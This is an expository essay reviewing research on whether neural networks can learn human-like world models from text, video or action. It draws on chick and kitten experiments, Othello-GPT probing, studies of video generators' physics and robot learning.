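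Networks did worse than chicks in a harder version of the experiment. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines*, raised chicks with one object in front of one background and then changed the background. The chicks still recognised the object. The researchers also put several kinds of network in control of simulated chicks and raised them in a virtual copy of the chamber, but all failed. They had learned the object and its background as a single picture. With only one background, the pictures' overall appearance gives a learner no reason to favour the object over the scenery, so the chicks probably brought something to the task that these networks lacked. It might be a built-in tendency to separate moving things from what stays still. ZWM's training encourages this separation, but nobody seems to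 have tried ZWM in the chamber.

The strongest evidence for innate content comes from the same laboratory. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever went behind another. The chicks still passed tests of object permanence. The researchers then raised other chicks in a world where objects that went out of sight always reappeared somewhere else, as if teleported. After seeing thousands of these events and no normal ones, these chicks still searched where the object had disappeared.

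If every hidden object in its training data turned up elsewhere, a network trained only to predict would learn to expect that, because doing so would reduce its error. The chicks did the opposite, so their expectation didn't come from what they saw. At least one animal therefore inherits something very like the principle that objects persist, though it could be a narrower rule, such as "look for your mother where you last saw her", which would produce the same behaviour without any general idea of objects.

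However, this matters less for a neural network than it seems to. An inherited rule helps a chick because it has to follow its mother on its first day, before it has had time to learn. A network has time to learn the rule from ordinary video, where objects do persist. V-JEPA learned it from such video well enough to handle simple scenes. Human babies also have time to learn, since they can't follow anyone for months, and we can't tell from the chick experiments whether babies inherit the rule anyway.

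## How much of the world can be learned from text?

People inherit what selection has put into their genes, as chicks do, but others also tell them what earlier generations found out. In parts of the Amazon, people live largely on bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, and spend days scraping, grating, washing and boiling it before they eat it. Families learn the procedure by copying their elders. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich points out in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that one person could hardly work it out alone, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste but can still leave enough cyanide to cause a slow poisoning that takes years to appear.

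People learn from each other's experience through cultural learning, and writing lets them learn from strangers too. Someone with hands and an evolved dislike of burns discovers that a steel mug gets hot, and writes it down. A network trained on that sentence learns the fact without being burned. Text therefore passes on some of what evolution and culture produced, which is why Karpathy can call pre-training a crude form of evolution.

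A network that learns from text learns with other people's help, as a child does. Dupoux and colleagues count a caretaker's instructions among the ways a toddler gets to know a new toy, along with trying it out, watching another child and imagining what it could do. But the toddler hears the instructions while holding the toy, whereas a language model trained only on text has just the instructions. Critics doubt that it can learn what words refer to from words alone.

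### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no system can learn meaning from form alone. Form is the words themselves, as marks or sounds, and meaning is the connection between those words and something outside language, such as the cup a speaker wants.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and studies the messages until it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has built and asks what B thinks of it. Another day, an angry bear is chasing her, and she asks what to do with only a couple of sticks. The octopus has never come across a coconut, a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller expect it to give vague replies,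 so that A eventually notices she isn't talking to B.

They also tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the bear scenario and some simple sums. It gave no useful advice and got the sums wrong. They argued that no model trained purely on text could learn arithmetic, but soon afterwards, in 2020, GPT-3 answered the same kind of sums correctly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, concludes that if something prevents a network from learning a world model by observation, nobody understands that obstacle well.

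Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights in the sky without knowing what made them move. Many theories fitted what they saw, and a preference for simple theories helped them choose. The octopus might do the same. It could notice that certain words come up at high tide, work out which words are about tides, and then move on to conversations about physics. He admits the octopus can't choose what to observe, which may slow it down.

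Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) gives the best defence of Bender and Koller's original argument. They meant the bear to illustrate what the octopus lacks, not to test models, so a model that gives sensible advice about bears doesn't refute them, and it may only be repeating a park service's leaflet. But Bender and Koller claim only that *some* test would eventually expose the octopus, so whenever a model passes one test, a critic can ask for a harder one. Michael warns that anyone who always does this has stopped considering evidence.

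He also thinks the GPT-2 trials were unfair. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a sum may not continue with the right answer. A model might have the relevant knowledge but not use it if the prompt doesn't call for it.

Arithmetic was a poor example for Bender and Koller to choose, because it consists of relations between symbols and depends little on anything outside them. A network's success at arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that it can learn about physical objects such as coconuts. But the octopus is also a poor stand-in for a language model, because it overhears two people who already know what coconuts are and have no reason to explain them to each other. Language models train on encyclopedias, repair manuals and children's books, whose writers were explaining things to people who didn't already know them.

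### Could anything think without senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) responds to the argument that language models don't think because they lack senses. He rejects its premise that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could.

Chalmers proposes a counterexample to the claim that thought requires senses: a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man whom God creates floating in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. The man still knows that he exists, but he isn't quite a pure thinker because he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers's being could begin with arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since the idea of a prime number doesn't seem to depend on sensation.

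Opponents could reply that all thought contains something sensory. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, for example, holds that even abstract human concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers answers that the evidence supports this for some concepts but not for all, and that we can't establish what other minds could do just from how humans think.

A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It would have only a theoretical idea of walking or dancing, it couldn't know how to ride a bicycle, and it might lack our ordinary sense of space. Its thoughts about the outside world would be mostly about structure, such as how many things there are and which of them cause which.

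Writers use the name "Obama" because of things Obama did, so a chain of causes runs from the man to the text. Chalmers thinks a being that only reads could think about Obama through this chain, much as we think about people we know only from newspapers. The same would hold for water and cups. If he is right, writers have already connected text to the world, and a reader without senses can refer to things without fully mastering every concept. This would answer a fair part of Bender and Koller's argument.

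Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they do think. His argument also leaves open how much a learner can recover about the world from text. He says a pure thinker couldn't master concepts of space and bodily action, which make up a large share of world knowledge. Experiments are needed to find out how much of these concepts can be learned from text.

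### A board inside the network

Researchers can look for a world model most easily when the world is very small. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. Othello-GPT never received these rules or a picture of the board. Each of the 60 squares where players can move was a separate "word", with nothing to show that C4 is next to B4.

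One version of the model learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version almost never proposed an illegal move. It can't have done this by memorising games, because a version trained on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves proposed illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

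The researchers used a probe to find out whether the network kept track of the board. As the network processes a game, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to predict a fact from these numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. If the probe succeeds on positions it wasn't trained on, the numbers contain that information.

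A probe might work out the board position itself instead of reading it from the network, so Li and colleagues also applied it to an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves. The last column below gives the probe's lowest error in any layer.

| Network | Illegal moves | Squares the probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
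| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

The network could still contain this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers in the middle of a game until the probe read one square as black instead of white. They used a procedure similar to training, but left the weights unchanged. When the network finished its calculation, its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using its record of the board to choose moves.

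This probe had a hidden layer of its own. Simpler probes, which only add up the numbers with different weights, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so a disc's label switches with every move. A simple probe can read these labels well. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

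Probes have also found information about the real world in models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, a model from Meta, the names of cities and landmarks, and trained simple probes to read latitude and longitude from its internal numbers. The probes also placed names they hadn't been trained on roughly where they belong on the map. Other probes estimated when historical figures lived. The model had seen no maps, only text, in which writers tend to mention nearby places together.

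Othello-GPT has done something close to what the octopus was supposed to be unable to do, since it recovered a hidden world from form alone. That world is pure structure, in Chalmers's sense. Nothing connects the model's representation of the board to a physical board of wood or plastic, and Bender and Koller could say that this connection is what they meant by meaning. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no description of a kitchen determines where everything in it is.

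### Good predictions from a bad map

A probe can show that a network has some information about its world, but the network's picture of that world can still be badly wrong. Keyon Vafa and colleagues made this point in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), where they trained networks on the turns that taxis take through New York. The networks nearly always proposed a possible turn, which would normally count as having learned the city.

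Vafa and colleagues used stricter tests. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same corner, and it should distinguish routes that end at different corners. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers drew the map that a network's answers implied, it contained streets that don't exist and streets that would have to pass over others. Unexpected detours also made the networks much worse at reaching the destination.

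Networks trained on random routes or random games formed more accurate world models than those trained on sensible ones, probably because random data includes strange situations that a competent driver or player avoids. The Othello-GPT results fit this pattern, although its random games also outnumbered the championship games by almost 180 to one. Human text is more like the championship games, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what could have happened.

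In a second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions very well. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied laws of gravity that made no sense and that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

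The astronomers Guerzhoy discusses were in a similar position for centuries. They predicted the planets' movements with epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, and the best of these systems predicted them more accurately than Copernicus's first models. Even people can make good predictions with the wrong theory, so a learner needs something else to guide it, such as the preference for simplicity that Guerzhoy discusses. The network in the orbit experiment apparently hadn't acquired a strong enough preference for simplicity.

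The question is about human-like knowledge, though, and people's knowledge isn't very coherent either. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, and many wrongly drew it still curving. People can also walk around a city for years with a distorted idea of its layout. They still cope with a closed road because they can look around and correct their mental map, which the taxi networks had no way to do. Both papers tested networks trained on one narrow kind of data, so they don't show how coherent a large model's knowledge is, but they do make a high prediction score less convincing as evidence of coherence.

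### Which parts of a concept text conveys

Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people and language models across thousands of ordinary words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025). The human answers came from two existing collections of ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. About 4,400 words appear in both. The ratings cover 18 features, which fall into three groups:

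- Seven features don't ask about a particular sense or movement, for instance how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine a thing is.
- Six ask how much people experience it through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight or sensations inside the body.
- Five ask how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, or the rest of the head.

Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions, with one change. The models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience a flower by smelling it. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had apparently trained on images too.

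People don't agree perfectly when they rate the same words, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. The table shows the number of features for which they found no sign that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
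| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Text alone worked very well for some features. GPT-3.5's ratings of how pleasant things are correlated at 0.90 with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But neither text-only model reached the human standard on any sensory or movement feature. That standard is also rather lenient, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people should resemble an average person, and individuals agree more closely with an average than with one another.

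Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models group words as people do, for example whether they place pasta closer to noodles than to roses when all the senses are considered together. The two OpenAI models did this almost as well for the senses as for the first group of features, but their average correlation with people was about 0.21 lower for movement. The two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and movement, with correlations about 0.23 below the first group for each. The models clearly did worse on bodily features, but only OpenAI's did notably worse on movement than on the senses.

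The models trained on images as well as text were closer to people than those trained on text alone, especially on features related to sight. Across the 18 features, how strongly a feature was related to sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The benefit extended to touch, perhaps because people can often see whether something is rough or soft.

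But images are not the only difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies publish too little to isolate the cause. Chalmers describes a more direct comparison, in which versions of GPT-4 with and without images got very similar scores on law exams and other written tests. The two findings are compatible, because images may help a model learn what a flower is like without improving its score on a law exam.

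Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness in movement. People may seldom describe their movements, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. GPT-4's results give some support to the first. It has no body, yet its ratings for the hand and arm had a correlation of 0.66 with people's, slightly better than its 0.64 for how exciting things are. A body therefore can't be necessary for knowing which things people handle. But a model could give "swing" the right score for arm movement without knowing how to swing a bat, so the ratings don't test knowledge of how to handle things.

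The ratings from OpenAI's models date from mid-2023, so they don't measure today's systems. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that Xu and colleagues added as a check, did about as well as GPT-4. The order of difficulty may hold for longer, with feelings and values the easiest to learn from text. Learning from text is also inefficient. According to Xu and colleagues, a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training data.

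### What blind people know about colour

People born blind have to learn about colour mostly from what others say, so studying them is a rare way to test how much language can convey about a sense the learner lacks. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked both groups to name the colours of common things. They also asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour, and why.

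Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars, because a banana's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's colour has a purpose, whereas a car can be any colour. The two groups also drew similar conclusions about invented objects that nobody could have seen or heard of.

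Blind people can understand the explanation of colour without knowing all the colour facts, which is the reverse of what one might have expected. Kim and colleagues suggest that conversation is better at giving people the same theory of colour than the same list of facts. People rarely mention that bananas are yellow, but their talk about ripening fruit, paint and traffic rules contains plenty of clues about what colour is for.

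This shows that someone can understand a good deal about colour without ever seeing it. It doesn't show that language is enough by itself, because the blind participants had human brains, had handled bananas and cars all their lives, and could ask questions. A text-only model has none of these advantages, yet Chalmers cites work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which such models arranged colours in almost the same pattern as models also trained on images. The text-only models had learned, for example, which colours are close to each other, though this is again structure and doesn't include what red looks like.

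### What people leave out

People rarely write down what everybody knows, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. The phrase "black sheep" is common although most sheep are white, and "pigs fly" may well appear in print more often than "pigs walk". A network that only counted phrases would get the wrong idea about both animals. Michael thinks that a good enough model could learn how the bias works and correct for it, just as a reader can infer from the phrase "black sheep" that black is unusual. This is plausible for sheep, because so many sentences depend indirectly on what sheep are normally like.

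Text also records, indirectly, much of what a person needs to know about a cup. Stories and manuals often show that cups break, that tea scalds, that "be careful" is a request, and that people are upset when someone drops a present from their grandmother. People talk most about causes, dangers, intentions and feelings, and places, dates and numbers are easy to write down. A network trained on text has more to learn from on all of these subjects than any child does.

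When a cup starts to slip, the fingers tighten within about a tenth of a second, before the person holding it notices. Since people don't notice the response, they don't write about it. Physiologists have measured it and published the results, so text does describe it, but the right force depends on how heavy and wet the particular cup is and how fast it is slipping. The hand senses these things through the skin many times a second.

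Cycling shows the same gap between describing a skill and having it. To turn right, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists do this without knowing it and would explain it wrongly to a learner. Engineers have worked out the equations, and a language model can probably recite them, but a beginner who has read them still has to practice on a bicycle.

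## Is watching the world enough, or must the learner act?

Someone who watched enough videos of cyclists could learn a lot about bicycles, though not how to ride one. They could predict, for instance, that a bicycle will topple soon after it stops, or that a child riding down a steep hill will pick up speed. Predictions like these are world knowledge, and researchers disagree about whether a learner has to act to get it.

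*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides of this debate. Some researchers argue that a network can't predict the next frame of a video well unless it has learned how things move, that they fall down, and how juice changes the colour of a glass of water. Others reply that a network that only watches can't change something and see what happens, so it is almost impossible for it to tell causes from correlations.

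### Cause and correlation

Suppose a learner watches 200 people carry mugs of tea across a café. Half the mugs are full and the rest are half full, but the learner can't see inside them. People with full mugs tend to use both hands.

| | Two hands | One hand |
|---|---|---|
| Full mugs | 36 spills in 90 | 8 spills in 10 |
| Half-full mugs | 1 spill in 10 | 18 spills in 90 |
| All mugs | 37 spills in 100 | 26 spills in 100 |

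The learner can see only the totals in the last row. Spills are more common with two hands, so it may conclude that using both hands causes them. But using a second hand halves the risk, from 80 to 40 per cent for full mugs and from 20 to 10 per cent for half-full ones. Watching more people won't correct the mistake, because two million carriers with the same habits would give the same percentages.

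An intervention settles it. The learner tosses a coin for each person and tells them to use one hand or two. The coin has nothing to do with how full the mug is, so each group gets about 50 full mugs and 50 half-full ones. On average, the two-handed group then spills 50 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.1 = 25 times, and the one-handed group 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 times. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference between seeing and doing like this:

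P(spill | two hands) = 0.37, but P(spill | do(two hands)) = 0.25

A learner that only watches can sometimes get the right answer. If the mugs were glass, it could compare full mugs with full mugs and half-full with half-full, then average the results: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, as in the experiment. To do this, it would have to see how much tea was in each mug and work out that the amount mattered. It could also learn from someone else's experiment, by watching another person in the café toss the coin.

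The figure of 37 per cent is also correct as a prediction. If the next hundred people who use both hands have the same habits, about 37 of them will spill their tea. A network trained only to predict what happens next therefore gains no accuracy by replacing it. The figure is wrong for a network that has to choose how to carry a mug itself or advise someone else.

### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the classic experiment on whether animals have to act in order to learn to see. *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963) describes how they raised eight pairs of kittens in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness, while the other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end of a bar, where its feet couldn't reach the floor.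 Whenever the first kitten turned or walked on, the bar and a system of chains moved the second in the same way. Both kittens therefore saw much the same things, but only the first could affect what it saw by moving.

Held and Hein then lowered the kittens towards a surface to see whether they would stretch out their paws, and tested them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a floor just beneath it on one side and far beneath it on the other. The active kittens reached out and always stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens didn't reach out, and they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of running around freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed both tests.

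Critics have questioned what the experiment shows. It tested whether kittens could use sight to guide their paws, so the passive ones may have seen the drop without knowing what to do about it. They may also have paid less attention, since what they saw didn't depend on what they did. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking around, as long as they had something interesting to watch. However, Hein, Held and Gower (1970) gave the same kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other while it rode. Afterwards it could guide its movements by sight only with the eye it had used for walking. This makes general weakness or sleepiness an unlikely explanation, although a kitten may still pay more attention when it walks.

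The carousel experiment is therefore good evidence that animals need to move to connect what they see with how they move, but much weaker evidence that they need to move to learn how the world behaves. The passive kittens' quick recovery also suggests that they lacked rather little.

### How animals build a map by moving

Pezzulo and colleagues make a broader case for action, which is why they object to building robots on top of language models. A child has handled things that break before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to knowledge the child already has. Pezzulo and colleagues also object that most robot systems are trained passively, on data that people choose rather than data the learner gathers.

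One of their examples is the system mammals use to navigate. A rat's place cells form a map of its surroundings and are in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. They work with grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. A single grid cell fires at many places, arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

The grid cells let the animal keep track of its position by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration:

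new position = old position + velocity × time

In this way, a rat that runs 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that it is 5 metres from where it started, and which direction leads back. Other cells track which way its head is pointing.

Each grid cell's pattern repeats, so a group of cells with the same spacing indicates only where the rat is within one repeating tile of the floor. When the rat runs off one edge of the tile, the activity continues from the opposite edge, like a spaceship in an old video game that leaves the screen on the right and comes back on the left. Joining both pairs of opposite edges makes a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and researchers have found this shape in recordings of grid cells. Groups with different spacings together narrow down the rat's position.

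The same system seems to do more than track the present. As a rat runs, its place cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence for places further along the path, as if it were looking ahead. During rest, the cells replay routes. The system also represents things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch and released the lever at a target pitch. Some of the cells that fire at particular places also fired at particular pitches. When people compared fictional characters by how competent and how popular they were, activity in the entorhinal cortex had the sixfold symmetry expected from a grid. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that abstract thought may partly be navigation that the brain has detached from walking.

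Some evidence suggests that the grid needs the animal's own movement to work. When Winter and colleagues pushed rats around in a cart, the rats' grid signals were disrupted (*Passive transport disrupts grid signals in the parahippocampal cortex*, 2015). These rats had already learned to get around, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether an animal must move itself to develop a grid.

According to Pezzulo and colleagues, much of the wiring is in place before the animal explores anything, and movement then calibrates it against the world. So the example supports the case for innate machinery about as much as the case for action. It also shows only how animals do it, and Pezzulo and colleagues accept that there may be other ways. They say it is unclear which features of the biological system are essential, and that active and passive learning may produce similar representations of some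 things, such as space.

An artificial network can do path integration without a body. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino and colleagues gave a network the speed and turns of a simulated rat and trained it to work out the rat's position. Some of its units developed patterns like those of grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues later found that training on this task produces such patterns only with particular design choices. But the network did learn to track the rat's position, and it needed a record of the rat's movements to do so.

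### A little robot data on top of a lot of video

The best evidence about how far watching can go comes from Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used to control a robot arm. After training on a million hours of internet video, the model could predict abstract descriptions of the missing parts of a video, but it could not take into account what a robot was about to do.

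To add this, they kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a second, smaller network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. People had operated the arm by remote control, and some of their attempts at tasks failed. For each frame, the recordings give the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open. An action is the change in these values from one frame to the next, recorded as seven numbers. The second network learned to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from the frames and actions so far. The encoder had been trained on more than 16,000 times as much ordinary video.

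The combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls a robot by comparing possible futures with a picture of the goal:

1. It turns the current camera picture and the goal picture into descriptions.
2. It generates 800 possible movements and predicts the description that would follow each one.
3. It keeps the movements that come closest to the goal, generates similar ones, and repeats this ten times.
4. The robot makes the best movement, and the system starts again with a new picture.

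Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that imitates recorded robot actions. Octo had already trained on over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the same collection of arm videos. Each figure combines ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
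| Move the gripper to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

A network that can pick up cups in a new room after so little robot data is impressive, but its success rates are still far below a toddler's, and 20 attempts per task are too few to measure them precisely. The system did better at picking up a cup and moving it than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes the shorter. One likely reason is that for the longer task it also got pictures of two intermediate stages, including one of the gripper already holding the cup, so people had done part of the planning. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by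 hand to find one that worked well, and the system took 16 seconds to choose each movement.

The experiment shows that a system can plan real actions after learning mostly by watching, if it also gets some examples of what actions do. Those examples can come from somebody else, since V-JEPA 2-AC never moved anything during its training. The comparison with Octo doesn't show exactly how much the million hours of video contributed, because the two systems differ in method as well as in data.

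### People born without arms

People can also learn about actions they have never performed. According to motor simulation theories, we understand what someone else's hand is doing by imitating the movement in the parts of our brain that control our hands. If this imitation were necessary, people born without arms should have trouble understanding hand actions.

Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza ran eight experiments with five people born with missing or very short arms for *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). With some variation between individuals, these people recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm and hand actions as well as a comparison group did. Most people see a moving arm as slightly further along than it is, except when that would put the arm in an awkward position. Researchers had taken this as a sign that viewers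 use their own motor system, but the participants with missing or very short arms showed the same pattern.

In a later study, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, people born without arms did recognise arm actions less well than leg actions when the film showed only moving points of light instead of a body. So having performed an action seems to help people recognise it when the picture is poor, although sight is enough when the picture is clear.

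None of these people had learned by watching alone. Many people without arms use their feet to eat, write and handle tools, so they know from experience how it feels to grip a cup and have it slip. They also have human brains. The studies show that a person can understand a particular movement without having made it. That is a good reason to doubt the strongest claims for embodiment, but it isn't evidence about a learner that has never acted.

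### Do video generators learn physical laws?

Video generators learn from recorded video, without ever acting in the world. They produce new video, often starting from a single picture, and researchers have tested whether it obeys physics.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks from random weights on up to three million simple simulated videos, in which a ball rolls at constant speed, two balls collide, or a ball flies through the air and falls. They then gave the networks the first three frames of a new video and measured how far the balls' speed in the frames the networks generated was from the correct speed.

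When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the range of the training videos, the best network's error was 0.012, which is almost perfect because the measurement itself has an error of 0.010. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither bigger networks nor more videos reliably reduced it. A network that had learned that a moving ball keeps its speed should have handled any speed.

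The networks seemed to copy the most similar training example instead. When the training videos showed only fast balls, going both left and right, a slow ball might suddenly reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a network could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave more weight to colour than to shape.

The models did much better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues made videos of falling and colliding objects, each using four out of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten of these for testing. With six combinations in the training data, 67 per cent of the test videos looked physically wrong, but with 60 combinations only 10 per cent did. This matters because most everyday situations are new combinations of familiar things, such as a cup on a tray on a moving train.

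For their Physics-IQ benchmark, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 real scenes, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and tested commercial and research models on them. Given the beginning of a scene, or just one frame of it, a model generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether things move in the right places, at the right times and by the right amount. Since even real events never repeat exactly, they filmed every scene twice and set 100 per cent as the agreement between the two films. The best model scored 29.5 per cent, and the models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked.

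Companies have since replaced those models, which date from 2024 or earlier, but *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best models still often generate events that break physical laws. In the *LikePhys* (2025) tests, models made the fewest errors with light and shadow and the most with fluids, especially rivers. In the *Apple-π* (2026) benchmark, models did worse when one process had to lead into another, as when a cup slides along a table and then falls, and worse with real scenes than with simulated ones.

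A model can fail such a test for different reasons, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, separated some of them. They trained six existing video generators a little further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models also received the movement of the ceiling. They were trained only to generate the right video and were not given any laws of physics.

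A swinging lamp allows a precise test because its behaviour differs slightly from the simplest theory. In that theory, a pendulum takes the same time for every swing, however wide. In reality, a wide swing takes a little longer. If Tₙ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the greatest angle, measured in radians, the time is approximately

T = Tₙ (1 + θ²/16)

A lamp takes 7.1 per cent longer to complete a 60-degree swing than a 10-degree one. The training videos showed little of this effect, because most of the lamps in them swung only slightly. It accounted for less than 1 per cent of the movement, measured by squared distance. Yet when given two seconds of a wide swing, five of the six models continued it with the longer timing.

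The results changed when the models got only one picture, of a lamp held out at 60 degrees and about to swing. Wan, a model from Alibaba, usually still got the timing right. Tencent's Hunyuan, which had been the second most accurate overall, kept the lamp motionless in mid-air. It had evidently learned enough to continue a swing but couldn't infer from a still picture that one was about to start. A test that gives a model one frame, as Physics-IQ often does, may therefore underestimate what the model has learned.

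Li and colleagues also found that Wan did more than copy its training examples. The training lamps had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. For lamps outside that range, at 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the timing of Wan's swings implied lengths within about 6 per cent of the true ones, whereas copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of at least 14 per cent. Wan could also handle three lamps at once, although it had trained on only one at a time.

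These models went beyond their training range when Kang and colleagues' networks could not, most likely because they had already learned from a great deal of varied video. Li and colleagues trained two other networks on the lamp videos alone. These fitted the familiar cases better than Wan did, but they often failed with new lengths and merged three lamps into one. The two studies test different laws, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, videos of nothing but rolling balls give a network little basis for learning the general rule rather than a narrower one, and every child learns in a more varied world than that.

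The lamp models, however, had more than a pure observer would, because their data included the cause (the ceiling's movement) as well as the effect (the lamp's movement). An earthquake's shaking also doesn't depend on the lamp, so it serves the same purpose as the coin in the café. When Li and colleagues halved, switched or stopped the shaking in the middle of a video, Wan changed the lamp's movement correctly in 60 of 63 cases.

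The models still had trouble with impacts. Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks on the floor and loses speed each time it lands. In the videos Wan generated, the block lost less than a third of the speed it should have. V-JEPA's weakness with collisions looks similar. Impacts and collisions are brief, so they make up very little of the training video. A toddler who bangs a spoon on a table, by contrast, creates a hundred collisions in a few minutes.

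### A robot that learns to count

*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) directly compared learning with and without a body. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten coloured balls one after another, recording a picture and its joint angles at each. One network received both and had to predict the next angles as well as the number of balls. Others received only pictures.

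With just 94 recordings to learn from, the network with joint data counted correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, against 60.6 per cent for a network with only pictures. Both had first trained on a large collection of photographs, which harmed the picture-only network. Without that earlier training, the gap was smaller, at 90.1 against 75.4 per cent. With all 946 recordings, the scores were 100 and 97.6 per cent.

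Then Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the joint data, pairing pictures from one recording with arm positions from another. The network still scored 96.6 per cent, so it can't have been learning anything from how the arm moved. They conclude that having to predict movements gives the network a useful structure, even when the movements don't match the pictures.

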